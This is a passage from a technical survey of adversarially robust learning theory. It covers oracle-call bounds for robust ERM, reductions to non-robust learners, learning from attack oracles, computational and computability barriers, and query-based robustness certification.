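The 2019 learner runs RERM on about n^d subsets of its sample. Montasser's bagging learner makes on the order of d* calls to RERM, plus a term for the confidence level, and can run them in parallel. If d = 10 and d* is as large as possible, it makes on the order of 2,000 calls. Ordinary learning needs only three calls to ERM. Recent work that Montasser cites shows that a majority vote of three independently trained ERMs achieves the optimal sample size.

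Robust learning has no such shortcut in general. For every d and every sample size, Montasser constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. For any learner limited to d* − 1 RERM calls, one of these classes has a robustly realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. The learner may combine the returned classifiers in any way, but it can access the class only through the oracle.

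For d = 1, d* is 3 and the learner gets two calls. The class contains an enormous number of classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃, …, and on any input at most one of them disagrees with the rest. Suppose the calls return f₁ and f₂. Then there is an input a on which only f₁ answers 0, and an input b on which only f₂ answers 1:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| every other classifier | 1 | 0 |

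The adversary can turn some honest inputs with label 1 into a, and some with label 0 into b. A robust classifier must therefore label a and b differently, but f₁ and f₂ each give them the same label. A third classifier, f₃, would label them differently, and the majority vote of the three would label both correctly.

For this to work, the oracle must not return the perfect classifier, and the learner must not be able to identify a and b in some other way. The class is so large relative to the sample that, on average, about 3,000 of its classifiers make no robust error on the training data. The oracle may return any of them, and all but the perfect one fail on more than 99.9% of new examples. The input space consists of many copies of the same structure, with the inputs in each copy shuffled independently. A test example almost always comes from a copy that is missing from the sample. There,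 the learner may find the two inputs that f₁ and f₂ treat alike, but it can do little better than guess which of them is a. There are four combinations of which input is a and what the true label is. Whatever labels the learner gives the two inputs, it is wrong in two of these combinations, so its expected robust risk is close to 1/2.

For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers may dissent on an input. When d = 10, this limit is 1,023, so for any 2,046 classifiers the learner returns, half can dissent on a and the other half on b.

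This is a worst case over classes, and the worst-case class depends on the sample size. For halfspaces, d* = d, so bagging needs only on the order of d calls. A single RERM is enough for halfspaces against balls in the standard norms.

### Starting from an ordinary learner

Most training software minimizes ordinary error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, asked whether a robust learner could use such software as a black box. If U(x) never has more than k points, the learner can replace each of its n training examples with all its altered versions, keeping the original label. In the robustly realizable setting, an exact ERM on these at most nk points would be an RERM. But an ordinary learner guarantees only a small error on whatever distribution it is trained on. That error could include one altered version of every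 example, in which case the adversary could cause a mistake on every example.

Boosting removes the remaining errors. In each round, the reduction calls the ordinary learner on a small sample of the nk points, drawn according to their current weights. The number of rounds is on the order of log(nk), after which the majority vote of the resulting classifiers makes no robust training errors. This vote replaces RERM in an outer boosting loop like the 2019 learner's. The total number of calls is on the order of (log(nk))², plus a term for δ.

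If the spammer in the earlier example can replace one word in a 200-word message, and the learner has 1,000 training messages, log₂(nk) is about 31. If the spammer can replace three words, it is about 70. The number of calls rises only about fivefold, although k is more than 500 billion times as large.

The sample size does not depend on k. In 2020 it was about d·d*²/ε, up to logarithms, where d and d* describe the classifiers that the ordinary learner may output. Bagging the inner votes instead of boosting them lowers this to about d·d*/ε, because the votes form a class whose VC dimension is about d·d*, again up to logarithms. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the method as described lists all nk points. Montasser and colleagues avoid storing this list if the learner has a routine that samples alterations according to the current weights.

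For some classes, the number of calls must grow with k. Montasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of log k/log(2/ε) by constructing an unhelpful ordinary learner. This learner has a sequence of classifiers, each correcting all but a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's errors. On each call, it returns the first classifier with error at most ε on the given distribution. With ε = 0.1, each new classifier leaves 5% of the wrongly labelled alterations uncorrected, so when k = 10^18, it takes about 14 calls to correct them all. The lower bound grows like log k and the upper bound like (log k)^2, so the exact number of calls needed is unknown. If the perturbation sets can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of calls is enough in general.

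### Learning from attacks

Sometimes nobody can write U down, for example when a designer wants robustness to every change to an image that a person would not notice. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces knowledge of U with a perfect attack oracle. The oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns an alteration that the classifier mislabels or confirms that none exists. To defend against several kinds of alteration, a designer can build an oracle for each kind and call them in turn.

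A learner that combines this oracle with an ordinary ERM can be very slow. In an example from the 2020 paper, two honest inputs have opposite labels, and 2k possible alterations are divided between them at random. The ERM's outputs reveal as little as possible about the division, and the learner needs at least on the order of k attacks to determine it.

Online learners avoid this problem because they are designed to learn from each mistake. In online learning, an opponent presents inputs one at a time. The learner predicts each label and is then told the correct one, and some classifier in H must fit all the revealed labels. The Littlestone dimension of H, written lit(H), is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force the best deterministic learner to make. It also equals the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each branching point is an input, each branch is a label,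 and each path from root to leaf has a classifier in H that produces its labels.

For a class of 1,024 thresholds, the opponent can ten times present an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half and declare the prediction wrong, so lit(H) = 10, although d = 1. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep halving the interval forever. If inputs are stored as 32-bit numbers, the dimension is about 32.

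Montasser and colleagues' simplest method, CycleRobust, repeatedly goes through the training set and calls the attack oracle on each example. Whenever an attack succeeds, it gives the altered input, with the original label, to an online learner. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Suppose the current threshold is 5.5 and the oracle moves a training example at 5.8 with label 1 to 5.3. The online learner can then use the fact that the threshold must be at most 5.3, without being given the distance the adversary can move inputs.

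In the robustly realizable setting, every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, lit(H). For 1,024 thresholds, lit(H) is 10. Each pass of CycleRobust except the last includes at least one successful attack, so with 1,000 examples it finishes within 11 passes, or 11,000 calls to the attack oracle. The required sample size is on the order of (lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε.

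For many classes, lit(H) is far larger than d. A second method from 2021 made the sample size depend only on d and d*, but its number of attack calls was proportional to lit(H) and exponential in d and d*. Montasser points out that bagging reduces the exponential factor to a polynomial in d and d*. This works because CycleRobust makes no robust errors on its training set, so it can serve as the RERM, and bagging needs only on the order of d* RERMs.

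Some dependence on Littlestone dimension is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner may need about five attack calls for 1,024 thresholds even if it knows the distribution of honest examples exactly, and that the number of calls needed for thresholds grows in proportion to lit(H). For other classes, the proven lower bound is much weaker, on the order of log log lit(H). This bound is still infinite when lit(H) is infinite, so a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle, for every possible U, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line do not meet this condition, even though they are easy to learn robustly when U is known.

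Real attack algorithms can miss harmful alterations. To learn with such an attack, Montasser and colleagues run it on a stream of fresh examples, update the online learner after every success, and output the first classifier that survives a long enough run of attacks. If lit(H) = 10 and some classifier in H withstands every attack, surviving about 540 attacks in a row is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds on less than 1% of new examples. The online learner produces at most 11 classifiers, so the process takes fewer than 6,000 attacks. But the guarantee covers only that attack algorithm, and a better one may break the classifier easily. Adversarial training also relies on an imperfect attack, but it doesn't have even this limited guarantee.

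If the learner can keep updating after deployment, it can tolerate an attacker that is imperfect, changes its methods or is replaced by another. As long as some classifier in H withstands every alteration in U and the learner finds out the correct label after each attack, at most lit(H) attacks will ever succeed.

### When the adversary is partly known

A designer usually knows something about U. For example, the designer may know that the adversary can move inputs by some fixed distance, but not know the distance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learners that know only a family of maps that contains U. It shows that this knowledge, together with a perfect attack oracle, makes some classes of infinite Littlestone dimension learnable.

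Suppose the family contains ten candidate distances. The learner can train one classifier for each distance, run the attack oracle against each classifier on 500 held-out examples, and keep the classifier with the fewest successful attacks. This takes 5,000 oracle calls, regardless of the Littlestone dimension. The chosen classifier will be nearly as robust as the one trained for the true distance, because that one is among the ten.

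### Asking about points near the training data

All these methods give an altered input the label of the original. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the altered input has its own true label, which the learner may never discover from random examples, as in the example where the first two bits of every honest input agree. Gourdeau and colleagues returned to this problem in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), where they let the learner ask about points near its training examples. In the two-bit example, the learner can find out which bit the true rule copies by flipping the first bit of one training input and asking for the true label of the result.

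Label queries are less useful when the informative points are rare. Suppose inputs are random strings of 1,000 bits, the true rule outputs 1 when 40 particular bits are all 1, and the adversary can flip 20 bits. Almost every random input has label 0, but the adversary can turn more than half of them into inputs with label 1. To find such a point near a typical training input, the learner would have to guess which 20 of about 500 zeros to flip, and a guess would be right roughly once in 10^35 tries. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind on uniformly random inputs, an efficient learner with local label queries cannot withstand a stronger adversary than one with only random examples can.

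They therefore consider a more powerful query, in which the learner submits a classifier and a training input. The oracle either confirms that the classifier matches the true rule everywhere within some distance of that input or returns a counterexample. If this distance equals the adversary's range, an online learner can use the counterexamples much as CycleRobust uses attacks, and the learner's mistake bound limits the number of queries.

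If the learner can query even slightly less far from honest inputs than the adversary can move them, robust learning for all distributions becomes impossible for many classes. For instance, suppose the first six bits of every honest input agree, and the true rule is the majority of either the first three bits or the next three. Flipping one bit changes neither majority, so a learner limited to queries within distance 1 cannot tell the rules apart. An adversary who flips the first two bits makes the rules disagree, so the classifier must be wrong on the changed input under one of them.

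### When cheap attacks make learning easy

The perfect attack oracle receives the whole classifier, whereas the adversary in Ashtiani and colleagues' 2020 paper can only query a classifier h in H for its labels on chosen inputs. Given a set of unaltered inputs, the adversary's task is to find an altered version that h labels differently, for every input that has one. The adversary is perfect if it succeeds for every set of inputs and every h in H. It is proper if it queries only points in the perturbation sets of the given inputs, and efficient if its number of queries grows linearly with the number of inputs.

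For threshold classifiers and an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5, querying x, x − 0.5 and x + 0.5 meets all three conditions. If either of the outer points has a different label from x, the adversary returns it. If neither does, every point between them has the same label as x.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that if a perfect, proper and efficient adversary exists, the class can be learned in the robustly realizable setting with on the order of t·log² t examples, where t = d/ε². Their theorem also assumes that the class has a proper compression scheme. This means that about d log n of any n correctly labelled points are enough to reconstruct a member of H that is right on all n. The argument goes as follows:

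1. Run the adversary on each training example separately, answering every query with that example's label. These are the answers the perfect classifier would give, because a proper adversary stays inside the perturbation set.
2. Add the queried points to the training set, with those labels. If the adversary makes at most C queries per example, the enlarged set T has at most (C + 1)n points.
3. Compress T to about d log n points, from which the scheme reconstructs a classifier h in H that is right on all of T. The adversary would get the same answers from h as from the perfect classifier, against which it finds nothing. Since it never misses an adversarial point, h has none on the training examples either.
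4. Replace each retained point with the training example it came from and a short code for its place in the list of queries. Rerunning the adversary recovers the point, so a few original examples determine h, and the compression bound from the 2019 proof applies.

Step 3 works only if h belongs to H, because the adversary's guarantee doesn't cover other classifiers. This is why the compression scheme has to be proper.

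The same reasoning gives a better bound without compression. On any example where the perfect classifier is robust, another member of H is robustly correct exactly when it correctly labels the original input and the queried points. The adversary therefore has at most C + 1 options that matter. The bound for adversaries with few options then implies that ordinary ERM on T needs about d·log(C + 1)/ε examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors and the term for δ.

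Ashtiani and colleagues also stated the contrapositive of their theorem, that if a class is hard to learn robustly, its adversarial points must be hard to find. They argued that the extra difficulty of robust learning may therefore not matter against an adversary with a limited number of queries. This was reassuring in 2020, when the best general sample bound could be exponential in d. The 2026 bounds closed that gap, so no class of finite VC dimension is hard in this sense, and the contrapositive no longer gives any reason to expect attacks on these classes to be hard to find.

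A version of it still holds for proper learning. ERM on T is a proper learner, so if every proper learner fails on a class, that class cannot have a perfect, proper and efficient adversary. In the construction where proper learners fail, a centre in the group with m = 10 has about 10 million private points, and a classifier mislabels at most one of them. An adversary that can only query labels may have to try nearly all of these points, but one that knows the classifier's definition can find any mislabelled point immediately. Even when no efficient adversary is perfect, one that misses a few adversarial points may still succeed on most inputs.

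## Computational barriers to robust learning

A learner can have enough data to determine a robust classifier but not enough time to find it. The bagging learners of 2026 need on the order of d/ε examples in the robustly realizable setting, but a single call to RERM may take impractically long. Montasser points out that if some algorithm carries out RERM efficiently for a class and a map, bagging turns it into an efficient robust learner. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem, so an algorithm whose running time doubles with every added input feature is not efficient.

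Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, suggested that image classifiers might be so easy to attack because a moderate number of examples determines a robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can find it. They constructed a task for which they could prove a version of this. For images, other explanations are also possible: perhaps no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

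### A task that defeats learning from averages

Proving outright that a problem has no efficient algorithm is difficult, so Bubeck and colleagues considered only algorithms in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. In this model the learner submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within an error τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, the learner can estimate what share of the inputs with label 1 have a first coordinate above 3. About T/τ² examples are enough to answer T such queries, so 100 queries with τ = 0.01 take about a million examples. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fall within this model.

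Each input in the task is a list of p numbers, and the p-dimensional input space contains a hidden subspace with far fewer dimensions. In every direction perpendicular to this subspace, both classes follow the same bell curve. Along the hidden directions, the values of each class cluster around a set of points, and the two sets interleave without touching. A learner who knows the subspace can therefore separate the classes robustly. However, the mean, variance and higher moments of both clustered distributions match those of the bell curve up to a high order. A query therefore gives almost no information unless it matches the hidden subspace, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces to try.

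Bubeck and colleagues make the task easy for an ordinary learner by adding a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can erase the difference between the classes there. The learner must then rely on the hidden subspace.

On the order of p examples are enough to identify a robust classifier, because RERM over a finite list of candidates needs a sample proportional only to the logarithm of the list's length. But a learner limited to statistical queries must make a number of queries exponential in a power of p, even if the answers are exponentially precise. The theorem does not rule out algorithms that fall outside the statistical-query model, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believed the task was hard for these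 too. They noted that the only problems known to have both such a lower bound and an efficient solution involved linear equations over finite fields, while their task uses real numbers.

### Hiding the label behind a secret key

Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random without extra information. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can tell the classes apart. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that this method works only on the original string. If the adversary may have flipped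 10 of 1,000 bits, someone who knows the factors has to try more than 10^23 possible originals.

Degwekar and colleagues avoided this problem with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some of the bits have changed. They also used a pseudorandom function F_k, which returns one bit for every string x. Computing it is easy with the secret key k, but without the key no efficient algorithm can predict its value on a new string better than by guessing. Each example is built as follows:

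1. Draw a random string x and a label y, which is 0 or 1.
2. Let s be F_k(x) if y = 0, and the opposite bit if y = 1.
3. Encode x and s together as m bits, with a code that can recover them after up to m/8 flips.
4. Write y in front of the result.

An ordinary learner reads the first bit and makes no errors. A classifier that contains the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and compares s with F_k(x), so it withstands m/8 flips. If the adversary sets the first bit of every test input to 0, a learner without the key can still recover x and s, but to get y it has to predict F_k(x) for a new x. Its accuracy is then no better than a coin toss, although the adversary has changed at most one bit of each input.

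With a 128-bit key there are 2^128 candidate classifiers, and by the usual counting argument about 9,200 examples are enough for robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) to achieve a robust risk below 1% with 95% confidence. But trying every key would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys per second.

The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Gourdeau and colleagues gave a similar construction in 2019 that starts from any class that is already hard to learn without an adversary. They write each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the label. An adversary who can flip k bits can change the label bit but not the majority in any block of copies, so a robust learner would also have to solve the original hard problem. Since the true label is the same for every altered input, the result holds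 under both the constant-in-the-ball and the exact-in-the-ball definitions.

Degwekar and colleagues describe a variant of the task in which knowing the key does not help. They replace F_k with a function that no efficient program can compute much better than by guessing. A robust classifier still exists as a mathematical function, but no efficient program can compute it, regardless of training time.

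### Are these tasks too contrived to matter?

Degwekar and colleagues have a second construction that doesn't store the label in a bit of the input, a feature that could make the earlier results seem artificial. It uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings that satisfy certain linear equations. One class consists of the strings in the code, and the other of the same strings with every bit flipped. An ordinary learner can work out the equations from examples and generate new examples of both classes. Once the adversary flips a few bits at random, telling the classes apart means solving a version of learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A classifier with secret information about the code can still withstand on the order of √m flips in a string of m bits.

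This task is less artificial, but it still comes from cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse that explains why. Suppose that a robust classifier is right on at least 90% of examples, whatever the adversary does, but that one efficient attack keeps every efficiently learned classifier at 60% or below. Applying the attack to both classes produces two distributions that must be very different, because the robust classifier tells them apart, yet no efficient learner can distinguish them. Cryptographers can construct a one-way function from such a pair. If the learner can also generate new examples of each class, the task comes close to giving public-key encryption, with the attack as part of the encryption and the robust classifier as the decryption.

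Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification produced cryptographic tools in this way. They therefore suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier probably also have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

The theorem does not fully support that optimism. The converse requires a single attack that works against every learner, while real attacks are usually tailored to the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot derive one-way functions from tailored attacks. The theorem also counts any polynomial-time algorithm as efficient, though such an algorithm can still be far too slow for large networks. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and one that is hard even to state because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

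Computational limits can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a learning problem with a classifier that is robust only because the adversary lacks the computing power to find harmful alterations. An adversary with unlimited computing power would find far more of them.

### Halfspaces can be learned efficiently

Efficient robust learning is possible for some ordinary classes. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, give an efficient RERM for halfspaces in the robustly realizable setting. It needs a separation oracle for the perturbation sets. Given an unperturbed input x and a point z, the oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x). We can assume the sets are convex, because a halfspace that correctly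 classifies every point of U(x) also correctly classifies every point between them.

The algorithm has two nested searches. The inner search tests a candidate halfspace on a training example x by looking for a point in U(x) that the candidate mislabels. The points in U(x) and the points the candidate mislabels both form convex sets, so the ellipsoid method, a standard convex optimization algorithm, can find a point in their overlap or show that there is none. Each point found adds a linear constraint to the outer search, because a robust halfspace must label that point correctly. The outer search also uses the ellipsoid method, to choose a candidate that satisfies the constraints so far. In p dimensions, it takes on the order of p²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the numbers involved.

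For many perturbation sets, the inner search is trivial. For example, if the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, the worst perturbation shifts each one by r against the sign of its weight. The general theorem also covers less regular sets, such as rotations and translations of an image, as long as a separation oracle is available. Montasser and colleagues show that this condition is close to necessary, since any efficient method for computing the robust loss of halfspaces also yields an approximate separation oracle.

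Mislabelled training examples make the problem harder. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input, and the adversary can move inputs by up to r in one of the standard norms. A halfspace is robustly correct on an example exactly when the input is on the right side of the boundary and more than r away from it. The usual way to find such a boundary is to minimize the hinge loss, which penalizes examples in proportion to how far they fall short of that margin. But a mislabelled input far from the boundary incurs a very large penalty, which distorts the result.

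Montasser and colleagues therefore add a small reward for being far on the right side. The effect is visible with η = 10% and a reward slope of 0.1:

| Distance from boundary, on the correct side | Average hinge loss | Average adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5r | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 10r | 1.1 | 0.18 |

On average, the rewards from correct labels offset the growing penalties from wrong ones, so distant inputs no longer shift the boundary. The adjusted loss is still convex and therefore easy to minimize. The resulting halfspace has a robust risk of at most η + ε on the noisy labels, where a risk of η is unavoidable. The guarantee holds for a radius slightly smaller than r, such as 0.99r.

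This relies on the noise being random. If the wrong labels can follow any pattern, as in the agnostic setting, learning halfspaces is computationally intractable even when no adversary chooses the test inputs.

### Quadratic boundaries cannot, at full strength

The next simplest classifiers label an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Ordinary learning is still easy, because a quadratic is linear in its coefficients and linear programming can find them. Finding the worst alteration is harder. If the polynomial has no squared terms and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to r, the worst alteration is at a corner of the box of allowed changes. A box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, and no one knows an efficient way to find the worst one in general.

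Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, give an approximate search algorithm that either finds a harmful alteration in a box larger by a factor on the order of √log p or certifies that the original box contains none. A learner can use this search much as it uses the one for halfspaces. If some quadratic is perfect at radius r, the learner finds one that is robust at a radius smaller by the same factor. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, √log p is about 2.6, and the full factor is this number times an unspecified constant.

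Awasthi and colleagues prove that an efficient learner that must output a quadratic has to accept a smaller radius than r. Their proof relies on the standard assumption that randomized algorithms cannot efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The radius must shrink by a factor that grows like some power of log p. At the full radius r, no such learner can guarantee a robust risk below 1/4.

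This partly addresses the complaint about contrived tasks, since quadratics are a natural class and no secret key is involved. The data are still artificial, with on the order of p² points placed so that any quadratic that fits them must nearly equal a chosen one. The proof also does not rule out an efficient improper learner. Bagging is improper but would not help here, because it relies on RERM, which is hard to compute in this case.

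The same search technique found adversarial examples that a practical attack missed. Awasthi and colleagues adversarially trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and attacked it with the usual gradient-based method. In a sample of 800 images on which that attack had failed, their own attack succeeded on 244. It took about 200 seconds per image, which is far too slow to use in a training loop.

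### When an altered input has its own label

In the results so far, the learner had enough data but not enough computing time. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, which compares the prediction on an altered input with that input's own label, a lack of data can be the first obstacle. If the adversary can flip even one bit, only trivial classes can be learned for every distribution, even with unlimited computing power. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore studied the case where inputs are uniformly random strings of p bits.

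They studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1, like the 40-bit rule in the example of local label queries. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and two such rules each depend on 40 of them, with none in common. In a million random examples, the chance that either rule ever outputs 1 is about two in a million, so the sample almost certainly cannot distinguish them. But on more than half of all inputs, an adversary with 20 flips can make the second rule output 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0. Any answer the classifier gives on such an altered input is wrong under one of the rules, so its risk is at least about 1/4 under one of them.

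A weaker adversary can only exploit rules that are short enough to show up in the data. With 10 flips, the outcome depends on the length of the rule:

- **60 bits:** The adversary can make the rule output 1 on fewer than one input in ten million, so always answering 0 is nearly perfect.
- **20 bits:** The adversary succeeds on more than half of all inputs, but about one random example in a million has label 1. Each of these rules out the roughly half of the irrelevant bits that are 0 in it, so about 15 of them usually identify the rule. This takes about 16 million examples.

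Each extra flip lets the adversary exploit rules about two bits longer, which multiplies the required sample by about four. With log₂ p flips, the sample is on the order of p², up to smaller factors. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of examples is enough against an adversary with on the order of log p flips, but not if the number of flips grows faster. The sufficiency result also holds for distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

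*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) strengthens the negative result by proving that the sample size must grow exponentially with the number of flips. It also extends the positive result to decision lists, which apply if-then tests in order. Gourdeau extends it further to lists whose tests each involve up to k bits, for any fixed k.

The negative results depend entirely on the definition of robust risk. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of only 2^(−40) for a rule with 40 bits. Monotone conjunctions on p bits have VC dimension p, so on the order of p/ε examples are enough in the robustly realizable setting, regardless of how many bits the adversary can flip.

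### When no program can learn robustly

Some robust learning problems cannot be solved by any program, however long it runs. The difficulty comes from perturbation sets with infinitely many points. Suppose each unperturbed input is the number of a computer program, and the adversary can replace program i with any pair (i, t), where t is a whole number. A classifier h labels such a pair 1 if program i stops at exactly step t, and labels everything else 0. We can easily compute h by running program i for t steps. But if program i has true label 0, the adversary can make h give the wrong label exactly when that program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

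So the robust loss can be uncomputable even when the classifier and the perturbation map are both computable. This does not always prevent learning. For example, if h is the only classifier in the class, the learner just outputs it.

In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) study when a program with no limit on its running time can learn robustly. They prove that some classes can be learned by a program in the ordinary sense, and can be learned robustly if the learner need not be a program, but cannot be learned robustly by any program. This holds even when a program can always decide whether z belongs to U(x), the set of inputs the adversary can substitute for x.

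For some classes, a program can evaluate the robust loss of every classifier, but no program can carry out RERM on samples that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. This matters in the agnostic setting, where the 2026 learners run RERM on such samples. Gourdeau and colleagues also define a computable version of the robust shattering dimension RS_U. They show that this version must be finite for a program to learn robustly, but that finiteness is not sufficient. They suggest that this might help with the open question of whether a finite RS_U is sufficient for robust learning when computability is not required.

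These results apply only when there are infinitely many possible inputs. An image stored in a fixed number of bits can be altered in only finitely many ways, so a program could in principle check them all, but the time this would take is still an obstacle in practice.

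## Certifying a classifier's robustness from queries alone

A hospital that buys a classifier may only be able to submit inputs and read the labels it returns. It can still estimate the classifier's ordinary error by submitting a random sample of its own labelled cases and counting the wrong answers. Robust risk is harder to estimate. One query shows whether an example is in the error region, but it may take many more to find out whether it is in the margin area, where some allowed alteration changes the classifier's label.

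Ashtiani and colleagues formalized this problem in 2020. A certifier knows the class H and the perturbation map U, receives a random sample, and can make label queries to a classifier h in H. The class is certifiable with respect to U if, for every ε and δ, some sample size and query budget let the certifier estimate the robust risk of h to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size and query budget are fixed in advance and must work for every h in H and every distribution.

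The formal definition gives the certifier an unlabelled sample, but the certifier also needs true labels. Suppose h labels everything 0. Its robust risk is 0 if all true labels are 0, and 1 if they are all 1, but the unlabelled inputs and the answers to queries are the same in both cases, so the certifier cannot distinguish them.

### Five queries for a diamond

Suppose inputs are points in the plane, H is the class of halfspaces, and the adversary can change the two coordinates by a total of at most 1. The set U(x) is then an ℓ1 ball, which in the plane is a diamond. If x and all four corners get the same label, so does the whole diamond, because a halfspace that contains the corners also contains every point between them. Five queries therefore determine whether an example incurs robust loss.

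By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to estimate a proportion to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 740 examples and 3,700 queries, for any halfspace and any distribution.

### No budget is enough for a disc

If the adversary can instead move an input by a straight-line distance of up to 1, U(x) is a disc. Ashtiani and colleagues show that halfspaces are then no longer certifiable. The proof uses a slice of the disc so thin that it contains none of the queried points.

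Suppose every honest input is the origin, with true label 0. The certifier must determine whether the boundary of h crosses the unit disc around the origin. Pick a point t on the circle and draw two lines parallel to the tangent at t, one slightly closer to the origin than t and one slightly farther. Let h₁ give label 1 to everything beyond the closer line, and h₂ to everything beyond the farther one. The adversary can reach the thin slice of the disc that h₁ labels 1 but no point that h₂ labels 1, so h₁ has robust risk 1 and h₂ has robust risk 0.

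The two classifiers disagree only in the strip between the lines. Any queried point lies on at most two tangents to the circle, so a finite list of queries rules out only finitely many choices of t. For any other t, we can make the strip narrow enough to contain no queried points. The certifier then gets identical answers from h₁ and h₂, and its estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 for one of them. With 100 queries evenly spaced around the circle, a slice almost 0.0005 deep fits between two neighbouring points.

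An adaptive certifier chooses each query based on the earlier answers. But each answer is one of two labels, so there are at most two possible second queries, four possible third queries, and 2^q − 1 possible queries in total for a budget of q. This set is still finite, so some strip avoids every query in it.

Ashtiani and colleagues proved the result for deterministic certifiers and left random queries to future work, but a short derivation covers those too. If t is chosen at random on the circle, then whatever queries the certifier's random choices lead to, the chance that any of them falls in the strip approaches zero as the strip narrows. For a narrow enough strip, the chance is below 1% on average, so it is below 1% for some particular t. The certifier then gives the same estimate for h₁ and h₂ at least 99% of the time, so for one of them it is wrong with probability at least 49.5%.

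### Accepting a slightly larger disc

A classifier that fails only because of such a slice would be perfectly robust if the adversary's reach were 0.05% shorter. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore also define tolerant certification, the counterpart of tolerant learning. It allows the certifier's estimate to fall anywhere between R_U(h) − ε and R_V(h) + ε, where V(x) is the disc of radius 1 + γ.

For halfspaces in the plane, a polygon now does the work of the diamond. Place k evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 + γ around x. The sides of the polygon they form come within (1 + γ)·cos(π/k) of x, so it contains the unit disc if

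cos(π/k) ≥ 1/(1 + γ).

If the adversary can change the label within the unit disc, some corner has a different label from x, and any such corner shows that the adversary can change the label within the larger disc. The share of examples that the certifier counts as vulnerable therefore estimates a number between the risks for the two discs. The certifier needs 8 corners for γ = 0.1, 23 for γ = 0.01 and 71 for γ = 0.001, and the number grows like 1/√γ. It makes one query for each corner and one for x.

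As with tolerant learning, the guarantee can be uninformative. If γ = 0.1 and every honest input is correctly labelled and lies 1.05 from the boundary, the risk is 0 at radius 1 and 1 at radius 1.1, so any estimate from 0 to 1 satisfies the guarantee.

For some simple classes, tolerance doesn't help. Let H contain, for every point a in the plane, the classifier that labels a as 1 and everything else 0. Like Cullina and colleagues' classifiers on a grid, this class has d = 1. Suppose again that every honest input is the origin, with label 0. As long as every answer is 0, the certifier can rule out only the points it has queried. The point a could still be elsewhere in the unit disc, making the robust risk 1, or outside the larger disc, making it 0. Choosing the queries at random doesn't help, because they hit a with probability zero for nearly every choice of a.

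A very small neural network can represent these single-point classifiers, even though they look contrived. The sum |z₁ − a₁| + |z₂ − a₂| is zero only when z = a, and a network can compute it with four ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A certifier has to succeed for every classifier in a class, so no class that includes these networks is tolerantly certifiable.

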